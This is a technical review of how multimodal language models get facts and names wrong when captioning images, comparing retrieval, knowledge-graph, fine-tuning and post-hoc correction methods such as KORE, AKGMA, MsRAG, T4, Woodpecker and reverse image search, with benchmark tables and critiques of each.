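A captioner that can't identify a particular bridge can avoid a false statement by writing "a stone bridge". The models tested on WorldVQA seldom avoided errors this way. Gemini 3 Pro gave an answer to 99% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and even GPT-5.1 did so for 78% of its own. Some of these answers were vague rather than false, and the prompt may have encouraged guessing by asking for as much detail as possible.

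The models' stated confidence wouldn't help much in filtering out wrong guesses. When Zhou and colleagues asked for a best guess and a confidence score, Gemini 3 Pro reported at least 95% confidence on more than 85% of the questions. Kimi K2.5 had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy among the models they compared, at 37.9 percentage points. A rule to publish only names with at least 95% confidence would therefore let through many errors.

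Less knowledge of an entity doesn't necessarily lead a model to make more false statements about it. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) tested older language models on text questions about popular and obscure entities. GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B both answered less accurately as the entities became more obscure, but GPT-4's hallucination rate fell while Llama 2-70B's rose.

### Known facts about unrecognised subjects

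When a model gives a wrong fact about a picture, it may have misidentified the subject or may lack the fact. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by testing four recent models, with 9 to 30 billion weights, on 1,257 questions about pictured entities. They used another language model to classify the errors, based on the wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, and it attributed 76.3% to misidentification. When the question named the entity instead, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

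Based on these figures, supplying the name would fix roughly 65% of all the errors. This supports the claim that much of the necessary knowledge is already in the weights. It also suggests that, for these questions, a source that can identify the subject, such as coordinates, a catalogue number or a news article, would be more useful than a large database of facts.

Models sometimes recognize what an image shows but lack a fact about it. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that confirms a picture shows a pale tussock moth but gives its native range as the east coast of North America instead of Europe and Asia.

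Even recognition can depend on how a model uses what it has learned. Min and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in only some of eight attempts, and inserted a hint into its reasoning just before it proposed a wrong name. Hints that gave a distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for a general description of the picture. The hints came from a language model that had been given the answer, so the models being tested may not have been able to find them without help.

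Min and colleagues then used a method called ClueRL to train two smaller models to look for such details. ClueRL rewards a model for correct names and gives extra credit to the part of its reasoning that mentions a useful detail. Average accuracy on three naming tests rose from 32.6% to 34.5% for one model and from 35.6% to 37.7% for the other.

ClueRL's gain of about two points is much smaller than K-Replay's gain of 20 points for OFA, although the tests differ. This is probably because training on COCO had taught OFA to leave out names it could produce, and K-Replay reversed this. ClueRL's models were already asked for the name directly, so they were less likely to leave out one they could produce. The rival view is therefore convincing for captioners that have learned to write generic captions, but much less so for subjects that a model doesn't recognise.

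A captioner could combine the two approaches by consulting a database only when its own knowledge is likely to fail. Vo and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from a model's internal values before it answers a question, whether it will fail to recognise the subject or get the fact wrong. In a small demonstration, matching each question with a suitable remedy, such as a repaired image, help with the name or outside facts, raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. The test included deliberately degraded images, so the gain on ordinary photographs could be much smaller.

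### Adding new facts by further training

An editor can add a newly opened bridge to a database without affecting any other entry, but adding it to a model's weights requires more training, which may damage the model's existing abilities. In *KORE*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to limit this damage while teaching a model about recent news and new entities.

KORE first turns each new fact into many training examples. GPT-4o writes conversations and questions about it, and software finds additional pictures for recognition and captioning tasks. This variety is meant to help the model use the fact in different situations instead of only repeating the sentence it was trained on.

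The second part restricts how the weights can change. KORE keeps a layer's original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two smaller matrices, A and B:

W = W₀ + BA

Let X contain the inputs the layer receives when the model performs a sample of older tasks. KORE chooses A so that AX is close to zero, then keeps A fixed and trains only B. Since BAX is also close to zero, the layer's output for those inputs stays nearly the same, however much B changes.

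The table shows two models' scores on questions about the new material and their average scores on 12 tests of older abilities. All scores are out of 100. LoRA trains two small matrices in the usual way, without KORE's restriction. Replay mixes in older training data.

| Further training | LLaVA-v1.5, new | LLaVA-v1.5, older | Qwen2.5-VL, new | Qwen2.5-VL, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 46.7 | 12.3 | 66.9 |
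| All weights | 16.6 | 31.7 | not reported | not reported |
| LoRA | 16.8 | 33.5 | 14.3 | 38.2 |
| Replay | 14.7 | 43.0 | 15.1 | 63.9 |
| KORE | 36.0 | 40.0 | 27.1 | 58.3 |

LoRA raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on new material by only 2 points and lowered its score on older tasks by nearly 29. With KORE, both models learned much more, but their scores on older tasks still fell by 6.7 and 8.6 points. Most of this learning came from KORE's exercises. Without them, LLaVA scored only 14.6 on new material. Without the restriction on the weights, it scored 35.8 on older tasks.

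The tests of older abilities cover skills such as reading text, mathematics and following instructions, but they don't directly measure whether a model has forgotten names and dates it used to know. One of them, POPE, tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present in a picture. LLaVA's score on it fell from 86.9 to 81.0 with KORE, so teaching the model new facts made it somewhat worse at this basic part of accurate captioning.

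Even after KORE's training, only about 31% of LLaVA's responses about the new material contained the expected answer. A database entry would be far more dependable for a bridge that opened last month, provided the captioner can identify the bridge in the picture.

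## Knowledge graphs with multimodal language models, from 2023

A multimodal language model holds many names and facts in its weights, but it is unreliable on rare subjects and usually names a subject even when the identification is doubtful. To help, software can look up facts in a knowledge base and add them to the model's input before it writes the caption, or check the finished caption against the knowledge base and have the model correct it.

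### How AKGMA selects its facts

AKGMA, the captioner that Li and colleagues tested on UniKnowCap, receives its facts before it writes. It works as follows:

1. An object detector, Mask R-CNN, finds the objects in the picture. Software turns the results into search terms for Wikipedia and links the entries it finds to a knowledge graph.
2. A selection network starts from these entries and follows links through the graph, collecting triples until it has enough.
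3. A small language model, OPT-1.3B, reads the triples together with the image features. Software converts its output into vectors that the main language model can use.
4. Another program draws up a scene graph, a set of triples about what is visible, such as (Donald Trump, wearing, hat). A separate module feeds this information into every layer of the main model.
5. The main model, Vicuna-7B or Qwen2.5-7B, writes the caption from the image, the converted facts and the scene graph.

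The second step is needed because the number of facts grows quickly with distance. If every entry had 20 links, there would be 20 entries one link away and up to 400 more two links away, most of them irrelevant to the picture.

The selection network learns by reinforcement learning. At each step it receives the image, the triples chosen so far and the newest entries, and it gives a probability to every link leading out of those entries. Training raises the probability of choices that earn a high reward:

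reward = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × caption quality

To measure relevance, the software finds Wikipedia pictures whose background text mentions the new entry. It then compares these pictures and their descriptions with the training picture and its human caption. "Orchestra" should score well for a picture of a timpanist, because many Wikipedia pictures whose text mentions orchestras look like it and have descriptions similar to its caption.

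Caption quality is the sum of a CIDEr score and a score for how well CLIP can use the caption to pick out the right picture from 100. The second score favours distinctive details over phrases like "two men standing". Neither score directly tests whether a chosen fact is true of the picture.

In Li and colleagues' opening example, the graph links timpani to orchestral performances and concert halls. They argue that such links can stop a model from placing the timpanist in a church, as two of the other models did. But orchestras also play in churches, so the links make a concert hall more likely without ruling out a church. AKGMA's caption sensibly gives no location and mentions the timpani, the man's flannel shirt and the sheet music.

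### More facts, more hallucination

UniKnowCap contains 5,873 pictures from fields such as medicine, technology, food, history and popular culture. ChatGPT proposed the keywords, software collected more than 30,000 pictures from the web, and experts chose the final set. Each picture has several human captions of 20 to 30 words. The subjects are varied but, as in KnowCap, limited to things that a language model could name when asked.

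Li and colleagues compared several ways of supplying facts on these pictures. GPT-4V rated the captions from 1 to 10.

| Facts supplied | Recognition accuracy | CHAIRₛ | CIDEr | GPT-4V rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 8.1 | 76.0 | 8.12 |
| All within one link | 54.2% | 8.3 | 80.7 | 8.30 |
| All within two links | 51.3% | 8.9 | 82.1 | 8.42 |
| Chosen by a random walk through the graph | 57.4% | 8.0 | 77.3 | 8.27 |
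| Chosen by the selection network | 77.1% | 7.3 | 83.6 | 9.26 |

When AKGMA chose which facts to add from its graph, recognition accuracy rose by 29.1 points and CHAIRₛ, the share of captions that mention absent objects, fell by 0.8. Adding every fact within two links raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, and more captions mentioned absent objects than with no graph. MERGE's background graph similarly added many names that the journalists hadn't used.

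Even a random walk gave better recognition accuracy and a lower CHAIR score than adding all the neighbours. The walk probably supplied fewer facts, so the model would have had fewer irrelevant ones to copy. The selection network reached 77.1% by choosing from the same graph, and its lead over the random walk suggests that it learned something useful.

Captions generated with all facts within two links scored higher on CIDEr and with GPT-4V than captions generated without a graph, but worse on CHAIR. A developer who looked only at the CIDEr and GPT-4V scores would have chosen to add the facts without selecting among them.

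The share of captions without a correct keyword fell from 52.0% to 22.9% with the full system. Any or all of the remaining 22.9% could misname their subject, and as with K-Replay, the number of wrong names could still have risen. The fall in CHAIR is encouraging but small, at about one caption in 125.

AKGMA also did better than models that rely on knowledge stored in their weights. On UniKnowCap, Qwen2.5-VL had a recognition accuracy of 40.8% after training on the same data, and K-Replay reached 46.8% at best. Li and colleagues found that AKGMA's accuracy depended less than K-Replay's on how often a subject occurs in pretraining data. A knowledge graph should help in this way because it can store rare facts as reliably as common ones.

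Some of AKGMA's advantage could come from test subjects that also appeared in its training data. It was trained on two million Wikipedia pictures with background text, and the main article doesn't describe a check for overlap with UniKnowCap. But a version trained without the Wikipedia pictures still reached 72.8%, so overlap is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

The graph also raised CIDEr on COCO from 138.2 to 149.3, even though COCO's captions contain almost no names or encyclopaedic facts. Part of this gain may come from rewarding the system for CIDEr during training, which teaches it to select facts that lead to the usual wording.

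### How can an object detector recognise a president?

One example picture shows Donald Trump and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, on a golf course. Other models' captions described two men in white polo shirts, while AKGMA's caption named both presidents and mentioned Trump's thumbs-up and their golf clubs. AKGMA's input included the triples (Donald Trump, position, U.S. president) and (Alexander Stubb, position, Finnish President).

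Mask R-CNN can't normally supply these names. Its usual version detects COCO's 80 kinds of object, which don't include timpani. It would label both men "person", and searching Wikipedia for "person" wouldn't lead to either president. Some other component must have recognised the subjects.

Li and colleagues don't explain how their system gets from a detected person to a particular name, or report how often it links to the right entry. The linking step may use a model trained to recognise Wikipedia entities in pictures, since they cite earlier work on recognising millions of them. CLIP could also recognise a face as famous as Trump's.

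Without this information, it is hard to say what produced the 77.1%. The versions with all neighbouring facts did much worse, even though they should also have received the right name if the linking step usually found it. Perhaps the extra facts made the language model less likely to use that name. Alternatively, the linking step may often have found only a general entry, and the selection network may then have reached the right name by following links that suited the picture.

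A captioner needs fewer facts if distraction is the problem, but better recognition if the problem is linking, because choosing different facts about the wrong president won't correct the caption. Supplying the correct names by hand, with and without the other facts, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Another example shows that the generated inputs can themselves contain factual mistakes. For a picture of Napoleon entering Berlin in 1806, the scene graph labels his soldiers the French Revolutionary Army. That army belonged to the republic, which ended when Napoleon became emperor in 1804. Li and colleagues report that the caption still correctly identified the event and the Brandenburg Gate.

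### Searching for each object separately

*MsRAG* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies the subjects of an image by searching for pictures that look like them. It is designed for captioning without a question from the user. Without a question such as "Who made this phone?", the system has to select which objects to look up and which facts to report.

The system first detects the main objects and cuts each one out of the picture. It sends every cut-out to online visual search engines and to an offline database of about 1.1 million animals, plants, cultural relics, scenes and products. It keeps the top three results from each source, and a small language model summarises them.

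The next step depends on what the searches return:

- **One object.** The captioning model first judges whether the retrieved text fits the object, and can reject it.
- **Several objects.** Software draws a marked box around each object and puts the same mark beside the text about it.
- **No results.** The model describes the picture from its own knowledge.

The marks address a weakness of MERGE, which finds the right names but doesn't show the captioner which face each one belongs to. One test picture shows an official on public trial and includes a news text that mentions another person. The captioner identified this other person as the one on trial when the marks were missing, but correctly named the official when they were included. Both names were in its input, so a check for matching names alone might have missed this very damaging error.

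Qiao and colleagues asked people to rate captions for pictures with several objects. A caption got 0 for using no real-world knowledge, 0.5 for using some and 1 for using all the relevant outside knowledge. The average score was 0.41 without the marks and 0.77 with them. The offline database also raised the average, from 0.21 to 0.77 for cultural relics and from 0.48 to 0.75 for animals and plants. The scale gives informative captions higher scores, but it has no separate penalty for false statements.

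Web search was already good at recognising public figures, but it often returned nothing useful for products and only a broad group, such as a genus, for plants and animals. The offline database supplied useful information when web search didn't for 62% of the cultural relics and 31% of the plants.

In a blind comparison, people ranked captions by how accurate and rich the knowledge in them was. MsRAG beat a more ordinary retrieval system with all four language models tested. GPT-4o's average score rose from 6.1 to 7.9, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 4.5 to 7.2. But for pictures of people, three of the four models gained only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

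The test somewhat favoured MsRAG. Qiao and colleagues collected pictures that had caused failures in their own applications and included many from the fields their database covers. The ranking also combined accuracy and richness, so a longer caption could win despite an extra mistake.

The examples include at least two doubtful or false facts. The ordinary retrieval system correctly named the Temple of Dendur, now in a New York museum, but dated it to the second century BC, at least 80 years too early. MsRAG's caption named the temple and the museum without the false date. In another example, MsRAG named four German footballers as Bastian Schweinsteiger, Fritz Walter, Miroslav Klose and Manuel Neuer. The best-known Fritz Walter captained West Germany in 1954 and died in 2002, seven years before Neuer first played for the national team. Qiao and colleagues present this caption as a success,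 but Walter's name is almost certainly wrong unless the picture is a montage.

The offline database also contains errors. A sample entry describes a statue of Mazu, a sea goddess, and then calls the same statue Guanyin, a Buddhist figure. A captioner could identify the statue correctly and still copy the wrong name from the entry.

Developers also use knowledge-rich captions as training data, where one wrong name can affect many later pictures. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on an image model from Alibaba, describes "knowledge captions" that add background information to pictures so that the model learns world knowledge along with visual content.

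### What happens when the article is right

The effect of finding the correct subject is easier to measure with T4, which writes short explanations of pictures. *Tell as You Want* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the text for children, students or scholars. If the user doesn't ask a question, the system predicts one, such as what a figure in a painting symbolises.

T4 then searches a collection of Wikipedia articles in two stages. It first compares the picture with the articles' pictures or descriptive data and keeps the closest articles. It next divides these into passages and chooses the ten that best fit both the picture and the question. The final text comes from a series of smaller steps:

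1. The model describes the parts of the picture that matter for the question.
2. It breaks the question into smaller ones, usually beginning with the name of the subject.
3. It answers these with the help of the passages.
4. It combines the answers into a short text.

Yao and colleagues tested the system on pictures from InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, two collections of questions about subjects such as animals, plants and landmarks. All the versions below use the same step-by-step writing. The last one receives passages from the article known to be correct.

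| Passages supplied | InfoSeek, correct name | InfoSeek, correct answer | Encyclopedic-VQA, correct name | Encyclopedic-VQA, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 32.7% | 17.7% | 23.7% |
| Found by the search | 56.1% | 47.4% | 28.1% | 39.3% |
| From the correct article | 85.2% | 61.3% | 66.2% | 73.4% |

Retrieval nearly doubled the share of correct names on InfoSeek, and supplying the right article raised it by another 29.1 points. On Encyclopedic-VQA, where the system searched about two million articles instead of 100,000, retrieval raised the share less and supplying the right article raised it much more. Failure to find the right article is therefore a major cause of T4's errors. The results also fit Min and colleagues' finding that models correctly answer most of the questions they had failed once told what the picture shows.

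Even with the right article, the model could write an incorrect text. It failed to give the expected name for about a third of the Encyclopedic-VQA pictures. Some of these failures may be harmless, since the test compares character strings and could mark a common name wrong when the reference answer is a scientific one. But nearly 39% of the InfoSeek answers were wrong even with the right article, so errors also arose in choosing the passage, understanding it or writing the answer.

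Selecting facts is easier for T4 than for a general captioner because the user's question narrows the choice. If someone asks whom a park is named after, T4 can ignore when the park opened and how large it is. AKGMA receives no question, so it has to predict which facts a reader would want.

A model can misidentify a place and still give a plausible explanation of its name. In one example, models were shown a picture of a clock beside a beach in Jacob Riis Park, New York, and asked what the park is named after. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, without retrieval, identified the place as the Long Beach Boardwalk and explained that the city was named for its long beach. T4 identified the park correctly and answered "Jacob Riis".

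### Checking a caption against its own picture

Correcting a caption after it is written has a practical advantage: the same checker can work with many captioners, and nobody has to retrain them. An early system of this kind for multimodal language models is Woodpecker. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, describe five stages:

1. A language model picks out the main objects in the caption.
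2. It writes questions about them, such as how many dogs there are or what colour a car is.
3. An object detector counts the objects, and a visual question-answering model answers the other questions.
4. Software turns the answers into statements, such as "There are 2 dogs."
5. The language model rewrites the caption to agree with these statements and adds the coordinates of the objects it mentions.

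Yin and colleagues call the statements a "visual knowledge base", but it contains only information extracted from the picture. They say they are more concerned with errors about the visible scene than with errors about the world. Woodpecker could therefore remove the train from the caption about Kelso Bridge, but it has no source for who designed the bridge.

Its results are good for visible objects. On the object test POPE, it raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy from 54.67% to 85.33% when the absent objects were chosen at random. LLaVA rose only from 86.00% to 87.67%. The four models tested had very different scores before correction, but all scored between 85% and 88% afterward. This suggests the object detector largely determined the corrected answers.

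Because the detector makes mistakes, correction can also remove true statements. LLaVA's precision rose from 87.50% to 95.93%, so its "yes" answers became more reliable, but its recall fell from 84.00% to 78.67%. In a caption, the same change would mean fewer invented objects but more omissions. The test used only 50 pictures in each setting, with six questions per picture, so small differences are weak evidence.

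Later methods split captions more finely. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) describes a pipeline that breaks a caption into single claims, so "He is tall, thin, and pale" becomes three. A multimodal model receives the picture and one claim at a time, and the software compares the probabilities it gives to the answers "True" and "False":

hallucination score = −log(max(p(true) − p(false), ε))

The small positive constant ε prevents the software from taking the logarithm of zero or less. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 and "False" 0.1, the hallucination score is about 0.22. If it gives "False" the higher probability, the score takes its highest value. The pipeline keeps claims that score below a threshold, and a language model removes the rest from the caption.

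This works best for claims that can be checked against the picture. The model would also assign a probability to a claim about when a bridge opened, but it would have to rely on its weights, perhaps the same ones that produced the mistake. Such claims can instead be left out of the check. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes instructions for a judge to ignore statements about history and other non-visual facts. That is reasonable for a test of visual agreement, but a caption with a false construction date can pass it.

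### Checking names against a graph

Shamima Hossain's system, which *Beyond Generation* describes, does check captions against outside facts. Her knowledge graph covers landmarks and their locations, with triples such as (Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka) and (Dhaka, capital of, Bangladesh). For each picture, the system works as follows:

1. **Write.** Qwen2-VL-2B, a small multimodal model, writes a caption.
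2. **Extract.** The program spaCy picks out the names in it.
3. **Match.** Software looks for each name in the graph. If there is no exact match, it turns the names into vectors and accepts the closest entry if the similarity is at least 0.85.
4. **Verify.** It checks the caption's claims about the matched names against the graph. A caption that placed Lalbagh Fort in Delhi should fail here.
5. **Rewrite.** The model produces a new caption with the verified names and facts in its prompt.

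Over 100 pictures, the original captions contained 55 names that Hossain counted as hallucinated, and the corrected ones contained 38. By her formula, the improvement is:

(55 − 38) / 55 = 30.9%

The paper reports 31.8%, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion. Her criteria for counting a name as hallucinated matter much more. They included absence from the graph, a match below the threshold and claims the software couldn't verify.

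Hossain compiled the graph by hand, so many real places are missing from it. A fifth of the evaluation set was meant to show landmarks that the graph didn't contain. If one of these pictures shows Kelso Bridge and the model names it correctly, the software won't find the name in the graph, will treat it as a possible hallucination and may rewrite the caption as "a stone bridge". That rewrite would lower the count of hallucinated names by one, even though it removed a correct name.

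People also annotated all the names, which may have prevented some of these mistakes. But Hossain doesn't report how often the annotators disagreed with the graph, or how many correct names the captions contained before and after correction. The result is therefore evidence that the corrected captions agreed better with the graph, but weaker evidence that they were more accurate, for the same reason that DBpedia is a poor test of a captioner that copies from it.

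A name missing from a graph should count as unverified rather than false. The software could then keep the name, mark it for an editor or look for it elsewhere. It should treat the name as false only if other evidence conflicts with it, such as a reliable record that the picture shows another place.

Many errors also remained after correction. Hossain says that about 69% of the names in the original captions were wrong or hallucinated. If that figure refers to the same 55 errors, the captions contained about 80 names. If the corrected captions contained the same number, 38 errors would mean that nearly half the names were still wrong.

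She also compared three ways of writing down the facts. A hierarchy, which places a fort inside a city and the city inside a country, gave the highest entity accuracy, at 78.1%. Separate triples reached 72.3%, and a plain list of each landmark's properties reached 65.7%. But this measure counts a false name as a success if the software detects it:

entity accuracy = (names matched to the graph + false names detected) / all names

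Entity accuracy depends on the checking software as well as the caption. A caption with ten false names could score 100% if the software detected all ten.

An example list of extracted names includes Lalbagh Fort, Dhaka, Bangladesh and "UNESCO World Heritage Site". The fort isn't a World Heritage Site, so a checker should reject the claim that it is one. The relations described for the graph cover location, capital cities and types of building, but not heritage status. The software might flag the phrase because it's missing from the graph, but it could equally flag a true statement that another landmark is a World Heritage Site.

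The graph also records the fort's religious structure as "mosque". Someone who knows that Lalbagh Fort contains a mosque among other buildings would understand this relation, but a language model could easily misread it and call the whole fort a mosque. The check needs more relations and clearer ones, such as (Lalbagh Fort, contains, mosque).

### True facts about the wrong subject

The most serious gap in this kind of check is that the extraction and matching steps use the caption's text instead of the picture. If the picture shows another fort but the model generates "Lalbagh Fort in Dhaka, Bangladesh", the checker would approve the caption because every name matches the graph and every relation is correct.

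Adding a visual check may not help. The caption that misidentified Kelso Bridge as Chertsey Bridge would pass both a check that the picture shows a bridge and a check of its date, because neither verifies which bridge it is.

*KnowHal* (2026) counts a misidentified entity as a perceptual error, because the text conflicts with the picture, and a false property of the entity as a knowledge error. The Chertsey caption has a perceptual error but no obvious knowledge error. A graph is designed to catch false properties of correctly identified entities, such as "Kelso Bridge, designed by John Nash".

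Fuzzy matching could link a correct caption to the wrong subject. If the caption correctly names one Theatre Royal and the graph contains another, the two names may be similar enough to match, and the software would then add true facts about the wrong theatre. A stricter threshold would reduce this risk but would also reject more spelling variants of the right name.

To catch a caption that misidentifies what a picture shows, a checker needs evidence found by starting from the picture, such as another published copy. *RW-Post* (2025) describes a fact-checking agent that compares a picture's caption with the text around a related picture found elsewhere, looking for differences in the date, place, event and people involved. If a photograph posted as a recent flood appeared three years earlier in a report from another country, this comparison could expose the error even if everything the post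 says about the recent flood is true.

Ten websites may show a popular photograph with the same false caption because they copied it from one another, so the photographer's original post or a news agency's archive would be much better evidence.

Evidence also helps a model more when it comes early. Min and colleagues found that a distinctive visual clue raised accuracy by 13.3 points when inserted before a wrong name, but by 7.2 points when inserted just after the model had proposed it. A general description inserted after the wrong name didn't help. They tested the models' reasoning rather than finished captions, but the results suggest that a correction prompt should include specific evidence about the subject instead of just asking the model to look again.

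### Live search before writing

Searching the web with the picture can provide such evidence before the model names the subject. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) distinguishes three tools. Text search uses words to find web pages, image search uses words to find pictures, and reverse image search uses a picture to find similar pictures and the pages they came from. Only reverse image search can start without a guess at the subject's name or a description of it.

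Image descriptions work poorly as search queries. When Tonglet and colleagues searched for news articles using captions written by Qwen2.5-VL, most errors came from captions that were too generic to match a specific headline. A captioning model that can't identify what a picture shows is likely to produce the same kind of generic query.

Reverse image search also returns look-alikes, so newer systems check the results. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) describes an agent that can search with a selected region of a picture, such as one building in a street. The agent compares the returned thumbnails with the original before relying on a web page's title. *ToolSmith* (2026) describes a tool that ranks matches by how likely they are to show the same subject. If no match is useful, the tool must give a reason and suggest another step, such as cropping the picture or searching with text.

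These checks should help with the mistake that Hossain's graph can't detect, because the system compares pictures before it accepts a name. They still depend on the model's ability to distinguish similar bridges. A page that clearly shows the same photograph is much stronger evidence than one that shows another stone bridge with the same number of arches.

Recent tests of live search mostly use questions about pictures, not captioning tasks. *MMSearch-Plus* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2026) contains 311 tasks that require repeated searches with pictures and text. An agent has to use small visual clues to work out facts that aren't in the picture, such as the date or venue of an event. A captioner would need the same skill to describe a concert photograph accurately, but it would also have to decide whether the date and venue belong in the caption.

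A method that scores well on question answering may not do as well at captioning. Qiao and colleagues tested their system, MsRAG, on question answering and found that ordinary retrieval did better when the question was informative and the picture had one main subject. MsRAG did better when the picture contained several objects and the question gave few clues, which is closer to captioning.

It is also hard to tell which step of a live search failed. *Fix Before Search* (2026) tests retrieval with Google Lens, a visual search service, but reports only whether the final answer was correct, because web results are hard to match to a specific entity. A model might answer correctly from its own weights after a useless search, or incorrectly after finding the right page. Search results also change from day to day, so researchers who want to repeat a test need to save the pages.

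MsRAG is the clearest of these examples of captioning with live search, but its models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at rejecting bad matches. Researchers could test this by having one current model caption the same pictures with and without search, then asking people to count the correct names, wrong names and false facts in each version. The test should include some pictures that have never appeared online, because a search engine can't find other copies of them.
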